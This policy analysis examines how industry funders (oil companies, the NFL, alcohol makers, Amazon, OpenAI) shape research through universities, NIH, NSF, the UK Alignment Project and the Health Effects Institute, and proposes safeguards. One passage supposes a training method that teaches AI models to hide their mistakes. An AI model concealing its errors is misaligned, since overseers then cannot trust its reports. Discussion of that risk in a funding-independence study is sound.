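The contracts protected the right to publish better than anything else. The National Institutes of Health recommends delaying publication by no more than 60 days, which gives a company time to file a provisional patent application and remove confidential information. The contracts allowed delays ranging from 75 days, in a consortium led by the University of Texas, to a year at the Colorado School of Mines, where Chevron could also hold back students' theses. Stanford's contract gave sponsors 60 days to review a paper and set no maximum delay after that. A delay of a few months may matter little for a paper on plant enzymes, but it would matter a great deal if the paper contained evidence that a product already on sale was dangerous.

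Control over inventions also affects who can check the research. At least four contracts gave sponsors commercial rights to earlier academic work that they had not paid for. Most offered only weak or moderate protection for researchers sharing data and methods with colleagues elsewhere. Stanford's revised 2008 contract was better because it dropped the sponsors' five-year period of exclusive rights. Stanford also published its contract after pressure on campus, which private universities rarely do. Its researchers could thus share their results quite freely, though the sponsors had decided which projects to fund.

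BP put $2.5 million into a two-year project at Arizona State University to make fuel from bacteria, with the prospect of another $20 million to $25 million if the idea worked. In October 2009 BP ended the contract because the field no longer suited its market interests. The Department of Energy evidently still saw promise in the work and later awarded it a $5.2 million grant. Depending on a company for renewed funding can therefore steer researchers towards its plans even when nobody disputes their findings.

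Several universities objected that Washburn relied too much on written contracts and overlooked customs and campus policies that also protect researchers. The objection is fair, because a contract shows what a sponsor may do, not what it did. She also examined only ten of the more than 55 agreements she identified, and the legal reviewers' scores for invention rights and data sharing were partly subjective. Washburn replied that the contract is the main, and perhaps the only, legally binding protection. Her reply is strongest for the rare dispute over a finding that could cost the sponsor money, when people are least likely to follow custom.

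The contracts are also limited as evidence because most of them paid for new fuels and processes that both the company and the researchers hoped would succeed. Such work seldom produces a result that hurts the sponsor, so it rarely tests the clauses.

### BP and the "Wedges" paper

Princeton's arrangement with BP looked better than most of the contracts Washburn studied. The university told Drilled that its academics completely controlled BP's contribution, and that BP had no part in selecting projects, carrying them out or presenting the results. The way the initiative's most famous paper was produced shows how much influence a sponsor can still have under such terms.

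Robert Socolow and Stephen Pacala, who ran the initiative, published the paper in *Science* in 2004. They argued that the world could control its emissions for decades by combining existing methods, each removing a "wedge" from the expected growth. Eight of their 15 wedges still used fossil fuels, and three involved carbon capture. More than 3,000 scientific papers have cited the paper, and Al Gore used its ideas in his film on climate change.

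BP was involved from early on. Its chief executive, John Browne, suggested the word "wedges" when Pacala showed him a chart. His climate adviser, Chris Mottershead, criticised the drafts, asked for a less academic tone and wrote his own version of the near-final text. He tried to add that climate science was "provisional" and proposed publishing under both BP's and Princeton's names, but the researchers refused both. They accepted several other edits, including one that moved a striking line to the top of the paper, though Pacala says they would have made these changes anyway. Pacala once offered Mottershead co-authorship, which he declined. The published paper named BP as a sponsor and thanked Mottershead in a footnote, but did not explain how much he had done.

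The refusals are good evidence that Princeton's researchers controlled what they wrote about the science. Michael Oppenheimer, a close colleague, doubts that feedback they disagreed with would have swayed them, though he called Mottershead's persistent comments on the paper's scientific ideas unacceptable. The paper also had a weakness that suited BP. It described all its wedges as already in industrial use, although carbon capture had barely been tested as a complete system. Pacala says the separate components were in use but concedes the wording was a "communications compromise".

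BP's larger influence came from choosing whom to fund, before anyone wrote a draft. It invited proposals from several universities and picked Princeton, where Socolow already favoured solutions that did not require giving up oil, gas and coal. The document for the 2016–2020 renewal said that the initiative's job was to "invent a future where the fossil fuel industries have not disappeared". Socolow agreed that BP's funding was probably conditional on his support for keeping fossil fuels. He and Pacala seem to have held these views sincerely, and it was far from obvious in 2004 that wind and solar power would become so successful. But sincerity was no more of a safeguard here than in the tobacco lawyers' special projects. Princeton's control over individual projects could not correct the assumption, shared by both sides from the start, that fossil fuels would stay in use.

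Documents that Congress released in 2024 show how BP expected to benefit from funding university research. One spreadsheet rated research plans at Princeton, Harvard and Tufts by how well they fitted BP's priorities, which included a shift from coal to gas. A public relations firm advised in 2017 that working with Princeton could help with "authenticating BP's commitment to low carbon", according to DeSmog's *How Oil And Gas Companies Infiltrate Higher Education to Maintain Influence* (2024). In 2020 BP's communications staff discussed how to publicise a Princeton study on reaching net-zero emissions. They wrote that much of it "directly aligns" with the company's strategy, according to Drilled's *BP Emails on Princeton’s Net Zero Study* (2024).

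These documents reveal BP's motives but do not show that researchers changed their work to please it. Democratic staff selected and interpreted the documents, and the companies had withheld or heavily redacted thousands more. Drilled's *BP Emails about a Princeton study that’s critical of the industry 2017* (2024) records a discussion at BP of how to respond to an unwelcome study from Princeton. BP kept paying for another eight years, which counts in Princeton's favour, although the study may not have come from the initiative BP funded.

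Other universities gave the industry a more direct way to influence publication. DeSmog reports that Louisiana State University let oil company donors review academic studies and influence research activities. Axios' *New documents shed light on oil industry's academic support* (2024) reports that Stanford's Energy Modeling Forum offered the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby group, access to research before publication. Stanford then began looking into the forum's funding.

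### Do oil-funded centres favour natural gas?

In a 2022 study in *Nature Climate Change*, Douglas Almond, Xinming Du and Anna Papp of Columbia University tried to measure whether the funding effect appears in the output of such centres. They analysed more than a million sentences in reports by 26 university energy centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, according to Russell Sage Foundation's *How Funding Sources Impact University Energy Center Attitudes Towards Natural Gas*. They scored sentences that mentioned particular energy sources using VADER, a program that applies fixed rules to judge how positive or negative a text is. Their own summary, Springer Nature Communities' *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*, states that fossil-funded centres wrote more favourably about natural gas than about renewables, while centres that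 depended less on fossil fuel money did the reverse.

*Comments on Almond et al* (Bordoff and Heal, 2025) disputes almost every step of the study's analysis. Bordoff and Heal are also at Columbia, and Bordoff works at its Center on Global Energy Policy, which the study had classed as fossil-funded. They point out that VADER scores the mood of a whole sentence, not its attitude to gas, so a sentence celebrating the end of natural gas would count as favourable to it. They had ChatGPT judge the 1,556 passages from the Columbia centre that mentioned natural gas. It rated 24 percent as positive towards gas, compared with 68 percent for VADER. About a third of the passages were fragments of tables, references and page headers, and the passage with the second-highest score was mostly a list of footnotes.

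This makes the scores hard to trust, but it doesn't show that the difference between the groups is false. Bordoff and Heal retested only one centre, and a bad measuring tool could also hide a real difference. Their objection to the comparison is more serious, because many of the centres without fossil funding study mainly climate change, while the Columbia centre also covers energy markets and foreign policy. A report on Russia's gas exports to Europe will discuss gas differently from a report on emissions, whoever pays for it. The study's other results were mixed. Centres with less fossil funding wrote more favourably about oil than the fossil-funded ones did, and more favourably about gas than about wind.

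The study is therefore weak evidence of bias, though its critics have not shown that there is none. Almost nobody else has tested for it. *Fossil fuel industry influence in higher education* (2024), the first literature review on these ties, found that academics had rarely studied them and that universities were not open about them. A better test would compare reports on the same question by centres with different funders, following a method that drug researchers have used.

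### Academic freedom and Princeton's reversal

Universities usually defend oil money on grounds of academic freedom. A Stanford committee advised against a ban in June 2024, calling academic freedom "an underpinning of good science". It also wanted closer oversight of the programmes that let companies join research groups as affiliates, according to Stanford University's *Committee on Funding for Energy Research and Education updates*. A faculty committee at Columbia reached a similar view two years later, according to Columbia University's *Report Upholds Values of Academic Freedom and Recommends Additional Transparency* (2026). The committee reasoned that scientists need money for laboratories and assistants, so blocking a source of funds restricts what they can study. It found no conclusive evidence of undue influence and asked for fuller disclosure.

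The Columbia committee also found that general gifts are more likely than sponsored projects to create conflicts of interest, because they receive less oversight and are harder to trace to particular work. This is awkward for the Center on Global Energy Policy, the university's largest recipient of fossil fuel money, which describes its contributions as general-use gifts that it can allocate as it likes (Bordoff and Heal, 2025, *Response to Nature Climate Change Study*). Both views are reasonable, because an unconditional gift gives the donor no say over projects, but the recipient still depends on the donor to renew it, and outsiders cannot easily see what the money paid for.

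Academic freedom is a good reason to let researchers accept company money, but not to give the company votes on the board or a veto over projects, because those powers restrict that freedom.

Princeton adopted a partial ban in September 2022, when its trustees voted to cut ties with 90 companies, including ExxonMobil, and stop accepting their research money. Princeton University (2022) announced a new fund to replace some of the lost support. The fund provides up to $2 million a year (Andlinger Center for Energy and the Environment, *Princeton establishes Energy Research Fund*, 2022). BP alone gave the Carbon Mitigation Initiative $2.1 million to $2.6 million a year from 2012 to 2017, but the ban did not cover BP, and its funding continued.

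The ban lasted about two years in its original form. In October 2024 Princeton began to allow money from the listed companies for research on reducing the environmental harm of carbon emissions. It said the earlier policy had "a disparate and unfair impact across our faculty", according to Brinded (2024), in *Princeton University to allow research grants from fossil fuel companies*. It also stopped disclosing which listed companies it had recently dealt with, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Princeton to Accept Certain Fossil Fuel Funds*. In June 2026 the company that manages Princeton's endowment also dropped its policy of avoiding fossil fuel shares, according to Tomlinson and Bonette (2026), in *Princeton Reverses Course on Fossil Fuel Divestment*.

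BP's funding ended with its last five-year contract at the end of 2025. *Princeton's Carbon Mitigation Initiative and BP End 25-Year Partnership* (Opperman, 2025) reports that Pacala said the decision was mutual and that BP was no longer ahead of other oil companies in preparing for a future without emissions. He expected some disruption but said the programme would continue because BP was not the only source of money for particular projects. Princeton's partial ban had covered which companies could provide funding, but not what a funder could do.

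### Model clauses

No contract can make a sponsor renew its funding, but better clauses could have prevented many of the other failures. A university that takes money from an oil company, or from an AI developer, could insist on the following:

- Academics with no financial tie to the sponsor hold at least two-thirds of the votes on the governing board.
- Independent experts rank proposals by published criteria. The sponsor has no veto, and nobody judges an application in which they have an interest.
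- The centre reserves part of its budget for questions that the sponsor did not propose, including whether the sponsor's products cause harm.
- The sponsor sees drafts only to identify confidential or patentable material. The published paper discloses any other comments it made.
- Researchers and students may publish after 60 days without anyone's permission.
- Researchers may share data and methods with other academics who want to check the results, and the sponsor gains no rights to work it did not fund.
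- The sponsor commits its money for a fixed term. It cannot leave early because of a finding or a change of strategy, and it pays for the completion of projects already under way.
- The university publishes the contract, the sums and every renewal document.

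## Government science agencies as intermediaries

A government science agency's ordinary rules already include many of the clauses that a university has to negotiate for, such as those that require outside experts to judge proposals and let grantees publish. Taxes pay for most of the agency's work, so it can survive the loss of a donor. Legislators can also demand its records when something goes wrong. A company that pays for research through such an agency benefits from its procedures and reputation.

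Companies usually give money to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) through the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, a separate charity that Congress created to raise private money for the agency's work. The company and the foundation agree on a sum and a broad subject, and one of NIH's institutes invites proposals. Outside scientists score them, an advisory council reviews the scores, and the institute decides which to fund. The foundation passes on the company's money, and the researchers publish as they would with any other NIH grant. In principle, the company influences only the subject and the terms of payment. In the 2010s NIH accepted two large gifts of this kind, from professional football and the alcohol industry, and both arrangements broke down.

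### The football league's brain research gift

In 2012 the National Football League pledged $30 million to NIH for brain research. The league called this an "unrestricted gift" and the largest donation in its history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NIH to walk away from $16 million of NFL gift* (2017). The league had a great deal at stake in the results because thousands of former players were suing it over brain injuries. Scientists had also found chronic traumatic encephalopathy (CTE), a degenerative disease linked to repeated blows to the head, in the brains of dead players.

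Doctors can diagnose CTE with certainty only after death. In 2015 NIH chose a team led by Robert Stern of Boston University for a study of how to detect the disease in living people, at a cost of about $16 million. The NFL objected that Stern was biased because he had criticised its proposed settlement with former players in a court filing. It also questioned whether the review was free of conflicts of interest. NIH's leaders considered the complaints and kept the award. The league then backed out of funding the study, as WGBH (2017) reports, and NIH paid for it from public funds.

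Democratic staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee investigated the dispute and concluded in May 2016 that the league had improperly tried to steer the money away from one of its critics, although its agreement with NIH gave it no say in choosing grantees. They also found that one of the league's medical advisers had belonged to a group that competed for the same grant and lost, and that he then helped press the league's objections. They criticised the foundation for not keeping the donor and the agency apart, but credited NIH with protecting its peer review.

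The league rejected the allegations, and one party's staff wrote the report. But nobody disputes that the league objected or that NIH ended up paying for the study. NIH decided to let the agreement expire in August 2017 with $16 million unspent, which suggests it no longer thought the money was worth the trouble. The NFL later announced it would distribute the remaining $16.3 million to other research on brain injury and disease, after its own discussions with experts.

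NIH enforced the rule that kept the donor out of selection, but the agreement did not oblige the league to pay for whatever the reviewers chose. Although the league lost the argument over the study, it kept control of more than half of its gift. If the foundation had collected all $30 million in 2012, the league could still have complained about Stern but could not have withheld his funding.

NIH did well on the first test of independence, whether an agency will publish results that hurt the sponsor, because it went ahead with a study that the sponsor had good reason to fear. It did badly on the second test, whether the sponsor keeps paying. Taxpayers paid the $16 million instead, which NIH could have spent on other research. A smaller agency might not have been able to replace the money.

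### The moderate-drinking trial

NIH officials resisted a donor in the football case, but in the moderate-drinking case, officials at the NIH's National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism sought donors for a trial that suited the companies that paid.

The *Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial* addressed a real scientific question. Many studies had found less heart disease among moderate drinkers than among people who drank nothing, but the two groups also differ in income, diet and past illness. Randomly assigning people to drink or abstain could show whether alcohol itself made the difference. The plan was to assign about 7,800 people aged 50 or over, all at high risk of heart disease, either to abstain or to take about 15 grams of alcohol a day, roughly one drink, for an average of six years, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva.

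The trial was to cost $100 million in total, and the alcohol industry was to pay two thirds of it, according to Movendi International, which campaigns against alcohol harm. The funders included Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard (Healio, 2018). The money went through the same foundation as the football gift.

In March 2018 the *New York Times* reported that officials and scientists had courted the industry for this money. NIH's director, Francis Collins, appointed an advisory group to investigate. According to PBS's *Controversial NIH study of moderate drinking will be terminated after scathing report* (2018), the group found "early and frequent engagement" with the industry from 2013 that appeared to be an attempt to persuade companies to support the project. Selected outside researchers also took part before NIH had formally invited proposals, so other scientists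 were competing for a project that some applicants had already helped to shape. In June NIH announced that it would end the trial, which had barely begun. *Is Moderate Drinking Protective Against Heart Disease?* quotes Collins as saying, "So many lines have been crossed that people were frankly shocked."

The officials had broken an existing rule, which Carome identifies in *Public Citizen Supports NIH Advisory Panel's Recommendation* as NIH's long-standing ban on soliciting donations. An agency may still accept the same money if a company offers it unprompted. Soliciting is riskier because an official who has to persuade a company to pay will naturally describe the research in terms the company likes, and may end up designing it to match.

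The advisory group thought something like this had affected the design. It doubted the trial could properly address other important effects of moderate drinking, such as cancer. NIH repeated this concern when it explained its decision in DAIC's *NIH Ending Funding for Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial* (2018). Heart attacks are fairly common among older people at high risk, so a trial of this size might detect a benefit to the heart within six years. Cancers caused by alcohol are rarer in such a group and take longer to develop. The researchers could have done everything correctly and still reported the possible benefit of a daily drink without measuring one of its main harms.

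The design can reasonably be defended, because a trial that could settle the question of cancer would need many more people and years, and perhaps nobody would pay for it. The investigators had also organised the study like other large NIH trials, with measures to guard against conflicts of interest. The evidence does not show that any company dictated which diseases the trial would count. But the design took shape while officials were trying to attract the industry's money, so nobody could say what they would have planned without it. The advisory group concluded that this cast doubt on whether the findings would be "actionable or believable".

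Peer review was little help, because officials and industry had discussed the research question before reviewers judged the proposals to answer it. Reviewers could reject a poor plan for studying alcohol and the heart, but it was not their job to ask whether $100 million would be better spent on alcohol and cancer. A study summarised by Movendi International found that the alcohol institute's leaders had ties to the industry beyond this trial. According to the study, the industry turned to them for help on science and policy, and they sometimes heavily criticised public health researchers in their correspondence with it. Officials who share the industry's views may steer research in its favour without being paid or pressured.

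### Amazon and the National Science Foundation

AI companies have used government agencies in the same way. In March 2019 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's academic computer science, announced a programme with Amazon on fairness in AI, chiefly whether automated systems treat some groups of people worse than others. Each side committed up to $10 million over three years. Amazon had an interest in the subject because, two months earlier, researchers had reported that its facial analysis software misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men, a finding Amazon disputed.

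NSF ran its usual peer review and said Amazon would play no part in choosing the grantees. Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, still criticised the programme in *Nature* that year. He argued that NSF was giving Amazon the legitimacy of its procedures in return for a tiny fraction of the company's research spending, and that this weakened public research as a counterweight to industry research.

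NSF's assurance that Amazon would stay out of selection addressed the concern that the company could reward friendly researchers or punish critics, as the football league had tried to do. But Amazon had still helped to launch a programme on a subject where its own products were under attack, and the programme treated fairness largely as a technical problem. Computer scientists can do excellent work on making a face recognition system equally accurate for everyone without asking whether a company should sell it to the police. Benkler's criticism is about the reputation and agenda that Amazon shared in, and it would apply even if the company never influenced a single grant.

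NSF and Amazon paid equal shares, roughly as government and industry do at the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. But Amazon had committed for only three years. NSF has since made larger agreements with AI companies. In August 2025 it announced $75 million, alongside $77 million from the chip maker Nvidia, for the Allen Institute for AI to build open models for scientists. NSF and Nvidia both want those models to work, so the project is unlikely to show what happens when a result hurts the company.

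### The Alignment Project

The most important current case is the UK's Alignment Project, which funds research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably act as people intend. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the government's technology department, launched the fund in July 2025 with about £15 million. By February 2026 it had grown to more than £27 million, including $7.5 million (£5.6 million) from OpenAI, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a government announcement.

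OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the fund's money. The other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud computing business, public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, several charities and some venture capital funds (UK AI Security Institute). No single company could close the fund by withdrawing, whereas the tobacco companies could close their research council that way. But OpenAI's contribution would pay for roughly a dozen grants at the average of about £450,000 a project, so losing it would still matter to applicants.

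#### Who selects the projects

The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grants in February 2026, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The grantees include mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists, and most grants fall between £50,000 and £1 million.

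AISI controlled most of this process. It checked applicants' eligibility, and then specialists judged short outlines for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. AISI calls these specialists "research sponsors", although they provide no funding. This stage removed about seven of every eight applications. Each shortlisted applicant then worked with one of the specialists for several weeks to improve the proposal. A separate panel assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the funding decisions. The specialists could not sit on the panel that judged proposals they had helped to write. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) explains that this rule was meant to avoid "advocacy bias". Several of the university contracts that Washburn examined had much weaker safeguards.

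OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant neither creates a new selection process nor influences the existing one. The money lets AISI support more of the projects that experts had already vetted. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, helps administer the grant.

The timetable makes this claim fairly plausible for the first round. Applications closed in September 2025, full proposals were due in mid-October, and AISI planned to decide in November. AISI announced OpenAI's contribution three months later. Unless OpenAI was involved well before the announcement, it could not have influenced which applicants reached the shortlist, but it could still have helped choose which of the vetted projects its money funded.

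The fund's rules would have allowed OpenAI to influence funding decisions. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* states that each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria" before the final decisions. This rule was in place before OpenAI joined, when Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business were already backers, though it does not show that either company used it. OpenAI's lack of influence therefore reflects its own conduct, and the rules would not stop it or another company from acting differently next time.

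Some of the money is also not pooled. Canada's AI safety research programme paid for the projects of four Canadian researchers, according to Amii (2026), an institute where two of them work. This is probably harmless, since governments often have to spend research money at home. But if one backer can pay for chosen projects, others may be able to as well. The fund would then lack the main protection of pooling, which is that nobody can trace a grant to one sponsor.

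#### What the fund studies

A company might reasonably support all 60 projects without fearing any of them. AISI asked for ways to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions and ways to design systems that would not attempt them (UK AI Security Institute, *Our priority research areas*). These questions are central to AI safety, and answering them would help everyone, including developers, but is less likely to produce evidence that a particular product is unsafe to sell.

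The projects that AISI highlights fit this description. Two economists and their colleagues are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. A group at Stanford is trying to make the results of training more predictable. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system that assesses the reliability of information and has little capacity to pursue goals of its own. LawZero's work could eventually embarrass the large developers if it showed that a safer kind of AI was practical, but a study of a model already on the market is a more immediate threat to them.

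OpenAI describes a similar division of labour. It says that developers are well placed to do research that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power, while outside researchers can explore conceptual and theoretical ideas. This is partly practical, because few universities can afford to train a frontier model. But it also leaves developers to study their own most powerful products while outsiders work on theory, a gap comparable to the one left by the tobacco council's grants for basic biology.

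The comparison has limits. AISI set the research priorities, and alignment is much more directly related to the dangers of AI than gene regulation was to the dangers of smoking. The institute also told applicants that it would accept work on new threats as well as defences, so the fund could support a project that exposed a serious weakness in a developer's safety methods. But one of the fund's assessment criteria might discourage such proposals. UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* asks applicants to consider how their research fits "industry or regulatory needs". A regulator may need evidence that a developer would not welcome, but an applicant who wants to satisfy both will propose work that both can use.

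#### Advisers, publication and payment

The fund's expert advisers have links to both its donors and its grantees. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Bengio, another adviser, has ties to LawZero, one of the first grantees. The advisers' stated role is to guide the fund's direction and research focus, not to judge applications, and distinguished experts in this field without such ties would be hard to find. AISI says it considers conflicts of interest throughout the selection process. Publishing who stepped aside from which decisions would make that easier to check.

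AISI's publication rules are weaker than those in the better university contracts. When applicants asked whether funders would have to approve their papers, AISI answered that it would decide any restrictions case by case, depending on the project and the funder. It expected standard grant rules to apply to most projects, with possible extra conditions for companies that accepted venture capital. Other backers may attach their own terms. This flexibility is understandable in a fund with so many kinds of donor, but the rules don't guarantee a right to publish after a fixed delay, which is the protection that matters most to a researcher with unwelcome findings.

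Researchers own what they invent, but the Alignment Project receives a free, worldwide licence to use it and can pass that licence on to others, possibly including the companies that back the fund. The licence is not exclusive, so it does not stop the researchers from sharing their work with anyone else.

AISI normally pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones. This protects public money from projects that never deliver, but it gives the funder regular opportunities to withhold payment. A grantee who abandons the original plan to pursue an alarming discovery needs the funder's agreement to keep being paid.

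#### The missing second round

A second round would have been the first real test of OpenAI's claim, because the company would have been a backer from the start. In February 2026 the government said the round would open that summer, and AISI repeated this on its website in March. By mid-August, AISI's website said that applications were closed and that the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026" (UK AI Security Institute, *The Alignment Project*). AISI still expected to offer other academic grants.

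The website gives no reason. AISI may have wanted to see what 60 new projects produced before funding more. There is no evidence that a donor withdrew or objected to a grant. But researchers who had planned around a summer deadline lost the chance to apply, and outsiders still cannot tell how the companies would behave if they were present throughout a selection process.

### What would test OpenAI's claim

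Even if OpenAI is telling the truth about selection, it could still benefit from a fund whose grants never cause it trouble, so the claim needs testing in more than one way. The simplest check would use the shortlist of 101 proposals, of which AISI rejected 41. AISI could publish short descriptions of all 101, with the panel's scores, any separate scores from backers and the source of money for each grant. Outside reviewers could then see whether a company had ever moved a project up or down, and whether proposals that might have embarrassed a developer did worse than others of similar quality. Applicants would have to consent, and some would not want their rejected ideas made public, so AISI might have to give the full records to an independent auditor instead.

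Correspondence would be even better evidence. Documents and emails revealed what the football league and the alcohol officials were doing, which neither gift agreement would have shown. Because AISI is part of a government department, outsiders can request its communications with OpenAI under Britain's Freedom of Information Act, although the government may withhold commercially sensitive material. OpenAI and AISI could also publish their grant agreement and a log of their contacts about the fund without waiting for a request.

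The arrangement will face a harder test if a grantee finds something that hurts OpenAI, such as evidence that a training method the company relies on teaches models to hide their mistakes. It would count in the arrangement's favour if the grantee published promptly, AISI publicised the result as readily as its other successes, and OpenAI gave money again. If OpenAI did not give again, the reason might be unrelated, since companies often change their priorities. A binding commitment to several rounds, paid in advance, would remove that ambiguity and close the gap in the football league's agreement.

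AISI has another reason to avoid a quarrel. It tests the leading models for dangerous abilities, and promises staff "priority access to top models" in its recruitment material. This access depends on the same companies that help fund its grants. Losing early access to OpenAI's models could be worse for AISI than losing £5.6 million, because it can ask the Treasury for money but not for models. Even without a threat from a company, officials might hesitate to fund or promote work that angered a developer they have to deal with every week.

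This is a risk, not a finding about AISI's conduct, and some factors weigh against it. AISI has its own budget and technical staff, and shielding a developer from criticism would badly damage its reputation. Developers also gain from its tests, because a government institute's willingness to examine their models reassures customers and politicians. They would lose that benefit if they shut AISI out.

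The British government's enthusiasm for AI may be harder to guard against. When it announced OpenAI's grant, its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called a lack of trust one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption and said that alignment research "tackles this head-on". Research that makes AI safer may well earn that trust, but research that finds a widely used model dangerous would reduce it, at least for a while, and the same department would have to welcome both. The alcohol case shows how far officials can go to accommodate an industry when both want the same result.

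AISI could reduce this risk without giving up the companies' money by keeping the staff who raise money or negotiate access to models out of decisions about research questions and grantees. Its guidance already separates the people who help with a proposal from those who judge it, but has no similar rule for fundraising or access. AISI could also ask each developer to agree in writing that nothing a grantee publishes will affect the institute's access to that developer's models. NIH's ban on solicitation would be difficult to copy, because AISI built the fund by assembling a coalition and still invites interest from new partners.

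## Joint government-industry institutes and the Health Effects Institute

Government and industry set up a joint institute together, share its costs and agree on its rules before anyone knows what the research will find. A company that instead pays for research through an existing public agency has to accept rules that the agency wrote for other purposes. The best-known joint institute is the Health Effects Institute (HEI) in Boston, which studies how air pollution affects health. It has kept the same two main sponsors for more than 45 years, and some people now propose copying it for AI.

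### Why carmakers and their regulator founded HEI

In 1977 a change to the Clean Air Act required American vehicle makers to test whether their emissions harmed health. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates those emissions, was on bad terms with the companies, and each side produced science to defend its own position. In *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (2022), Daniel Greenbaum, president of the Health Effects Institute (HEI) for many years, calls this "dueling, defensive science" that did not advance understanding. The head of EPA and the companies' chief executives looked for an alternative in 1978 and 1979, and HEI opened in 1980. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the prosecutor whom President Nixon had dismissed during the Watergate scandal.

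The carmakers agreed because the law required them to do research that few people would believe if they did it alone, and EPA agreed because it wanted evidence that the companies would find hard to attack. An institute that avoided the health effects of exhaust would have been useless to both of HEI's founders, whereas the tobacco companies could benefit from a research council that avoided the main question.

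### From payment to published report

Government and industry supply roughly equal shares of HEI's core funding. EPA pays through five-year grants, and about 20 makers of cars, trucks and engines pay the industry's share. Exaggerating the harm from exhaust would hurt carmakers, and understating it would hinder a regulator trying to protect health, so each sponsor has a reason to object if HEI's work begins to favour the other.

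The sponsors' only power over HEI's governance is approving its board of directors. The head of EPA and the main industry sponsors must both accept each member, so neither can fill the board with allies. This joint veto may keep out outspoken people as well as biased ones. No current employee of a sponsor may sit on the board, according to *Producing Credible Science for Decisions*, Greenbaum's testimony to Congress (2012). The directors appoint HEI's scientific committees without consulting the sponsors.

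Sponsors have more influence over the agenda. Like scientists, officials and campaign groups, they suggest topics for HEI's five-year research plan. They also comment on drafts of its calls for proposals. The Research Committee chooses the final priorities and writes the calls, according to HEI's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025).

Outside experts score the applications. The Research Committee examines the best ones for scientific merit, relevance and fit with HEI's other work, and the board checks the procedure before approving the choice. Sponsors have no vote at this stage. By contrast, the rules of Britain's Alignment Project let funders score applications.

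Committee members may not work for a sponsor, and they must not have shown "a lack of objectivity" in their field. The second condition should be applied carefully, because a company could use it against any scientist who had criticised its products, much as the football league objected to Robert Stern. Greenbaum told Congress that HEI should not exclude good scientists merely because industry, EPA or an environmental group had once funded them.

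The Research Committee follows each study through progress reports. Independent auditors also visit studies that involve human subjects or are likely to influence regulation. When a study ends, researchers must report every analysis they ran, including those that found no effect. This rule addresses the problem of unpublished trials that Oostrom found in drug research.

A separate Review Committee then examines the report. It had no part in choosing or supervising the study, so it has no stake in making the study look like a good choice. The committee consults outside referees, involves at least two statisticians and can demand the underlying data under HEI's contract with the researchers. It also writes a commentary on the study's strengths and weaknesses, which HEI publishes with the report.

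HEI publishes all results free of charge and makes the data available where confidentiality allows. The researchers may also publish in scientific journals. HEI takes no position on policy because its board fears that people would otherwise read later findings as a defence of its earlier advice.

These safeguards cost money. In the year to June 2025, about 57 cents of every dollar the Health Effects Institute spent on its core research programme went to the studies themselves. Planning and selection took 10 cents, supervision 4 cents, independent review 5 cents, and publication and communication 25 cents. These shares, from the accounts in the institute's *Annual Report 2025*, exclude general administration.

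### The 1986 audit

Congress asked its auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to examine HEI after its first few years. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) counted 49 projects with an estimated cost of $15 million. HEI had completed only four of them, though the auditors expected reports on another 28 by the end of the year. They considered the research high quality and found no reason to stop funding it.

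The audit also found that EPA got two dollars of research for each federal dollar. This ratio mostly reflects the funding rule rather than efficiency, because industry matched what the government paid.

EPA rated at least 44 percent of the research as highly relevant to current questions of regulation and policy. The auditors suggested more open dialogue between EPA and HEI so that more projects would suit both. HEI had kept its distance from EPA, and some of its work was less useful to the agency as a result. This is almost the opposite of the usual concern about sponsored research, which is that the sponsor has too much influence. Basic studies may still prove useful later, and an official's view of relevance in 1986 does not measure scientific value.

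Officials from EPA and the industry both told the auditors that HEI's work was credible and objective. Because the two sides were opponents, their agreement is some evidence that it was. But the institute was young and had published very little, and neither side had yet had to accept a finding that seriously harmed its interests.

### Reanalysing the fine-particle studies

That test came in the late 1990s and concerned two studies of fine particles, the specks of soot and other matter small enough to travel deep into the lungs. The Harvard Six Cities study, published in 1993, followed 8,111 American adults and found that death rates were 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, after adjusting for smoking and other risks. Two years later, a study using the American Cancer Society's records of about 550,000 adults found a 17 percent difference between the most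 and least polluted areas.

EPA relied heavily on these studies when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress questioned whether the results were reliable and demanded the raw data. Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality, so it refused to give critics the data and asked HEI to arrange an independent reanalysis. According to Greenbaum's 2022 account, EPA, industry and Congress all called for the reanalysis.

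HEI appointed an expert panel to oversee the work and chose a team that had taken no part in either study, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team had access to all the underlying data, including individual health records, and agreed to protect the participants' privacy. It first compared samples of the data with original questionnaires and death certificates, then recalculated the main results. In a second stage, it tried different statistical models and looked for other explanations, such as differences in income, climate or medical care between cities.

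The team published its report in 2000. The data were of good quality, the recalculated results were almost the same as the originals, and the link between fine particles and deaths held in most of the alternative tests. The Health Effects Institute (HEI) describes this as confirming the original findings, which is fair but omits two useful details. The link was stronger among people with less education, and it weakened when the team accounted for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant associated with deaths in the cancer society's data. A second group of experts, who had not been involved, reviewed the reanalysis before HEI published it.

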